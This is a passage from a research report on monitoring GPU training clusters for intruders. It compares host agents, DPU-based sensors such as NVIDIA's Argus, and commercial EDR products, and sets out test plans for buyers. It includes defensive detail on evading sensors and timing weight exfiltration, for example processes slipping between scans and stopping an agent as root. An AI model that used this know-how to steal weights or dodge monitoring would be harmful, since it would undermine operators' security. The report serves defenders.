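Wild and colleagues connected the sensor through a 10-gigabit port and used packet filters to manage very large flows. Other operators will probably need similar filters. They should still record the size and destination of any transfer they don't inspect, because a stolen checkpoint would also be a very large flow.

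### Who monitors a rented node?

A GPU cloud that rents out a bare-metal node usually gives the customer root access and a choice of operating system. The customer then has to install the agent, keep it working with new kernels and investigate its alerts. The provider normally keeps control of the switches and the management controller, and sometimes of a DPU. Because the customer could remove any agent from the operating system, the provider has to protect its other customers mainly by isolating the network and cleaning each node before renting it out again.

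This split leaves both sides with an incomplete view. The provider can measure how much data leaves a node but can't normally list the programs that sent it. Reading the host's memory through a DPU would reveal those programs, but many customers would object because the memory may contain their model. The customer can monitor the programs but usually can't inspect the switches and may be unable to verify all the firmware.

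Responsibility is harder to assign if the provider also supplies the system image and the scheduler. For example, an update to the provider's image might disable the customer's agent without either side noticing. The contract should specify who checks that the agent still works and who may reboot a suspect node.

CSCS uses a compromise it calls "managed autonomy". The vCluster teams run their own environments, while the central security team keeps visibility through shared tools. A commercial cloud could offer something similar, but some customers wouldn't want a provider to collect their command lines and file names.

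### What AI developers have described

Some companies that train large models have described the monitoring software on their nodes, mainly the software that finds faults. Lablup described the four small programs that collect measurements on each of its nodes, and Tencent's engineers described a network monitor that slowed one of their jobs. Both accounts are about performance and reliability, so they don't show whether the nodes also ran a security agent.

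In May 2025 Anthropic announced early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Such limits apply at the boundary of those systems, so they work whether or not the training nodes run an endpoint agent.

An AI laboratory that hasn't named a sensor may still be monitoring its training nodes. It has good reason to keep the details secret, because an intruder who knew which product it used could practise evading it beforehand.

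### When the perimeter is enough

The argument for light monitoring on compute nodes is that operators can closely monitor the cluster's perimeter without slowing a training job. An intruder has to pass through a login node to reach the compute nodes, and has to cross the cluster's boundary again to take anything out.

This reasoning holds up well for attacks by outsiders who scan for open ports or guess passwords. It is also fairly convincing for a cluster where a small team runs only approved containers and the compute nodes have no direct route to the internet. It gets weaker as more people can run their own code.

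Stolen credentials are the most familiar way to break in. Regeciova (2026), in slides on attacks against research computing, attributes 52% of observed password-spraying attempts worldwide to this sector. Password spraying means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. A second login factor stops most of these attempts. However, the NIST draft lets users move between nodes under the same identity without repeating that check, so an intruder who takes over an open session may not face it again. *Experiments with eBPF for Security* (Holanda Rusu, 2023) describes the work after a break-in as damage control and names data theft, movement to other machines and cryptocurrency mining as the main dangers.

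An attacker can run a malicious job without stealing a password. Regeciova lists a poisoned version of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, alongside a worm that spread in April 2026. If a researcher installs such a package and submits a job, the login is genuine, and the agent on the login node may not detect a problem unless it recognises the package. The scheduler then runs the malicious code on every node in the job, with access to the researcher's files. VSSAV's *Cyber Security in the HPC World in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Slovak Academy of Sciences' computing centre, stresses that schedulers run whatever code users submit.

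That code might then exploit a kernel flaw to gain root. An agent on the login node can't detect this, because it happens on another machine. DenyRoot might miss it too. Holanda Rusu acknowledges that DenyRoot can't stop attacks that change kernel memory directly or exploit a program with permission to run as root. Long training runs make such attacks easier. The NIST draft notes that a job may outlast the deadline for installing a security fix, so a month-long job could leave a publicly known flaw open for weeks on nodes where users run their own code.

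Once the intruder has root, file permissions on shared storage may not stop them either. The draft also treats connections between nodes in the same job as authorised, so an intruder who moves between those nodes may not trigger a network alert.

An operator can cover part of this gap without a full agent. A small sensor could report when a process changes user or a new process runs as root, both of which should be rare during a steady training job. The central servers could then compare those reports with the scheduler's records. A kernel exploit might avoid reporting the user change, but the intruder would still have to hide anything they ran afterward.

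Limits on outgoing data are still useful after an intruder controls a compute node, if a separate device enforces them. At 10 gigabits per second, the 204 GB model in the earlier example would leave the building in less than three minutes. At 10 megabits per second it would take about 45 hours, which gives staff a reasonable chance to notice. An intruder could shorten that to about 11 hours by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, with some loss of quality. A company that rarely sends large files out of its training cluster could impose such a limit. Few research centres could impose it on everyone, because their users legitimately move terabytes of results.

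## Which commercial products cover GPU clusters, and what has been shown about them?

At least a dozen security companies sell or plan products for AI data centres, but their announcements contain many more claims than measurements. Some products are ordinary Linux agents that run on the host. Others run on a DPU or analyse data from one, and cloud providers sell their own monitoring services.

### Ordinary agents on GPU nodes

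Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne and Sysdig sell agents for Linux servers. These agents need no special hardware, so an operator can install one on a GPU node if the agent supports the node's kernel and distribution. Depending on the product, the agent can kill a process, quarantine a file, stop a container or isolate the node.

CrowdStrike connects its agent with NVIDIA's hardware more explicitly. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that companies can deploy its Falcon platform in data centres that follow NVIDIA's Enterprise AI Factory design, a blueprint combining NVIDIA hardware with approved software. VentureBeat also reports that Falcon's agent runs on the DGX Spark and DGX Station. Both are desktop machines, so this provides little evidence about running Falcon during a thousand-node job.

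### Trend Micro's AI Factory EDR

The best-documented product without a host agent is AI Factory EDR, which Trend Micro launched on 28 October 2025 (Trend Micro, 2025). Trend Micro describes an agent that runs on the BlueField card and receives host telemetry there from Argus, NVIDIA's memory introspection service. The company's term "agentless" therefore applies only to the host. The product combines the telemetry with Trend Micro's threat intelligence to detect reverse shells, stolen credentials and similar signs of an intruder.

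Trend Micro also says the product can identify malicious model files, but doesn't explain how. Argus's developer says it reads only the kernel's data structures. Those can show a file's name and which process opened it, but not whether a checkpoint contains hidden code. The product would need another way to inspect the file, perhaps as it passes through the card.

The launch announcements gave few details of the promised containment. *Driving Security at the Speed of AI Agents with NVIDIA DOCA*, a later post from TrendAI (Trend Micro's enterprise business), lists specific responses. They include blocking single files, cutting a workload off from its data, and a read-only mode for suspicious but unconfirmed activity. File blocking depends on DOCA Vault, which may need a BlueField-4, so buyers with BlueField-3 cards may want to ask which responses will work.

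The read-only mode looks well suited to training, because the job can keep loading data while an analyst investigates. The job can't save checkpoints in this mode, but if they are 2.25 hours apart, as in Lablup's job, the analyst has a little over an hour on average before the next save fails. The mode wouldn't stop someone from stealing a model, because stealing it only requires reading it.

In TrendAI's example, a process opens a model file and then connects to an unknown outside address. The product links the two events and blocks the host's access to its storage servers. This block could come too late, because an intruder could load the whole file into memory within a few minutes before opening the connection. The defender would then need to block the outgoing connection, which the card can do only if the traffic passes through it.

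TrendAI claims that the product has no overhead on the host's CPU or GPUs, but says elsewhere in the same post that it has "minimal impact" on them. It gives no measurements for either claim. Trend Micro named no customer at launch, and neither did TrendAI (2026) when it promoted BlueField-based detection again in September.

### Other products that use the card

Palo Alto Networks has two products that use BlueField. Prisma AIRS puts a firewall on the card, and Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced in January that it had joined the Enterprise AI Factory design. Cortex XSIAM, the company's central analysis platform, can take data from Argus. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Reinventing Security for the Agentic NVIDIA AI Factory* (2026), customers enable this by downloading a content pack.

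CrowdStrike's equivalent was still a plan in June 2026. CrowdStrike (2026) promised to bring Argus data into Falcon Next-Gen SIEM, its platform for analysing security records from many sources. But it also said the two companies were "actively exploring" the integration, and advised customers to base purchases on features that already exist.

CrowdStrike made that announcement at the launch of Vera BlueField-4 STX, a platform for storage systems, so the integration may cover storage servers before training nodes. In *CrowdStrike Falcon Aims to See Inside the AI Factory*, Montenegro (2026) expected the first STX systems in the second half of 2026. Montenegro is an analyst at Futurum, which does work for many technology companies, but still considers it unproven that data from this layer justifies another kind of monitoring.

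NVIDIA validated nine partners' products for its Enterprise AI Factory design in January 2026. Ozery's *NVIDIA BlueField-Powered Cybersecurity and Acceleration Arrive on NVIDIA Enterprise AI Factory* lists them. Several have purposes quite different from EDR, such as managing containers. Check Point's product is closer to EDR because it uses Argus data to protect the host as well as the network.

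| Product | What runs on the card | Hardware | Status | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendAI AI Factory EDR | Argus and TrendAI's agent | BlueField; possibly BlueField-4 for file blocking | Launched October 2025 | Blocks files, quarantines data, read-only mode |
| Palo Alto Networks Prisma AIRS | Firewall | BlueField-3 | In NVIDIA's design since January 2026 | Blocks network traffic |
| Palo Alto Networks Cortex XSIAM | Argus | BlueField | Content pack announced June 2026 | Automated steps through Cortex XSOAR |
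| Check Point AI Cloud Protect | Argus; other parts not stated | BlueField | In NVIDIA's design since January 2026 | Not stated |
| CrowdStrike Falcon Next-Gen SIEM | Argus | BlueField-4 STX | Planned in June 2026 | Automated steps through Charlotte Agentic SOAR |

Most of these products depend on the same sensor, Argus. If a process starts and ends between two Argus scans, every product that relies on Argus will miss it, so buying two of them doesn't give an operator two independent views of the host. An operator who wants to run Argus, an EDR agent and a firewall on one BlueField-3 should test all three together, since they share its memory and processor.

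### Cloud providers' services

Amazon's GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring puts an agent on the customer's machine and reports suspicious activity, but leaves the response to the customer. Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection needs no agent, because it reads a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud can scan copies of a virtual machine's disks.

Vendors sell products that run an agent on the node, read its memory through a hypervisor, or copy its system disk. The two agentless methods don't suit a stateless bare-metal node, because it has no hypervisor and may have no system disk. An agent can work there if it supports the node's kernel.

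### Stated support for training clusters

In this table, "not stated" means that the vendor's announcements don't mention the feature or, for the last two rows, that the vendor's list of supported operating systems doesn't. The product may still work.

| Product | Bare-metal GPU nodes | Arm hosts | Slurm | Stateless images | RDMA networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Argus | Yes, with a BlueField card | Yes, Grace systems | Not stated | Not stated | Listed network events cover only TCP |
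| TrendAI AI Factory EDR | Yes, through Argus | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cortex XSIAM with Argus data | Not stated separately | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| CrowdStrike Falcon agent | AI Factory deployments; DGX Spark and Station | Yes, DGX Spark | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cortex XDR agent | Listed by operating system | Yes, some distributions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
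| Microsoft Defender agent | Listed by operating system | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The gaps under Slurm exist partly because these vendors design for customers who use Kubernetes. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Architecture* describes an Enterprise AI Factory built around Kubernetes, but many training clusters use Slurm. A product that labels its alerts with a Kubernetes container may not be able to link them to a Slurm job, and an analyst would then have to find the job's owner by hand.

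Even when a product supports GPU nodes, it may work only with certain settings. NVIDIA requires the BlueField card to be in DPU mode before Argus can run. Some operators use these cards as ordinary network cards and would have to reconfigure every node to run Argus.

NVIDIA validated the nine partners' products on RTX PRO Servers, which also differ from the hardware in a large training cluster. Their GPUs communicate over PCIe rather than the faster NVLink connections of a DGX B300. Companies use these servers to run models, graphics workloads and smaller training jobs. The validation is evidence that the software installs and runs on them, but Ozery reports no step times, attack results or node counts.

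### Why the market may be thin

A likely reason is that large training clusters have few buyers and relatively few endpoints. A cluster with 8,192 GPUs has 1,024 nodes. At an assumed $100 per endpoint per year, a vendor would earn $102,400 a year from it. Renting 64 such nodes for a week of testing, at $3 per GPU-hour, would cost about $258,000. The vendor could charge more per node or test on the customer's machines, but testing there would require the customer to give up expensive GPU time to help develop the product.

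Some potential customers also write their own tools. Los Alamos developed panhandle and CSCS developed DenyRoot. A large AI laboratory has the engineers to do something similar. Laboratories that buy a product may not want attackers to know which one, so public references could be scarce even if sales were good.

Vendors may also see more money in protecting AI agents (AI systems that act for a user, not security software), since far more companies use them than train large models. NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry, a BlueField-4 product from that autumn that uses Argus but mainly controls what AI agents can access. On 1 December, NVIDIA reported that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, TrendAI and others had run models for agent safety and security up to 20 times faster on its Groq 3 LPX platform. That speed helps when a product has to check an agent's request before allowing it, but has little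 to do with whether a sensor slows a training job.

Still, parts of the market are fairly mature. Host agents have been on sale for years. NVIDIA announced Argus in April 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia introduces DOCA Argus to bring real-time threat detection to AI infrastructure*, 2025), and its catalogue lists four releases since that September. NVIDIA also publishes a deployment guide for bare-metal hosts, *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2025). SecurityBrief names twelve security companies that are integrating their tools with STX. Kerravala's *Nvidia built the AI factory* (2026) notes that Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and Fortinet were already using NVIDIA's security platforms.

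Buyers mainly lack evidence. Montenegro expects vendors to compete less on access to Argus data and more on what they do with it. That should make products easier to compare, because a tester could send the same Argus records to two of them and see which one raises a useful alert.

### Tests a buyer should demand

Before signing a long contract, a buyer should insist on a trial with its own jobs on its own cluster, and the vendor should have to keep the same settings throughout. Otherwise a card could do well in both the speed test and the attack test by scanning every ten seconds during the first and every 100 milliseconds during the second.

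The speed test should compare step times with the product on and off, at several job sizes. The buyer should decide beforehand how much slowdown is acceptable. On 8,192 GPUs at $3 an hour each, a 0.5% slowdown costs about $1.1 million a year, roughly ten times the assumed licence fee.

The attack test should include cases that are difficult on a GPU node:

- Run a harmless program for 50 milliseconds, 200 times at random moments. A card that scans once a second should find about ten of the runs, while a host agent should record nearly all of them.
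- Hide a process and stop the host agent as root, then measure how long it takes for an alert to reach the central console.
- Escape from a container on an isolated node through an old, vulnerable version of NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. Kerravala describes a critical flaw of this kind that Wiz Research disclosed in 2025.
- Copy a dummy checkpoint to another node over RDMA and then send it out of the cluster, noting which of the two transfers the product reports.

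Tests need to repeat each attack many times to measure a product's miss rate. If a product detects all 30 attempts, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 detections without a miss.

To count false alarms, the buyer should run ordinary jobs for a month with automatic responses off and record every action the product would have taken. Some of the jobs should have unusually many processes and open files, because Argus has configurable limits on how many it tracks. The security team needs to receive the warning Argus gives when it reaches a limit, but by default Argus stores its records only on the card.

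The trial should also cover routine maintenance. After restarting a few hundred nodes, staff can check whether each still appears exactly once in the console. They should then install the next kernel and confirm that a harmless test event still raises an alert. The contract should set a deadline for the vendor to support new kernels and let the buyer publish the results, because some software licences forbid customers from publishing benchmarks.
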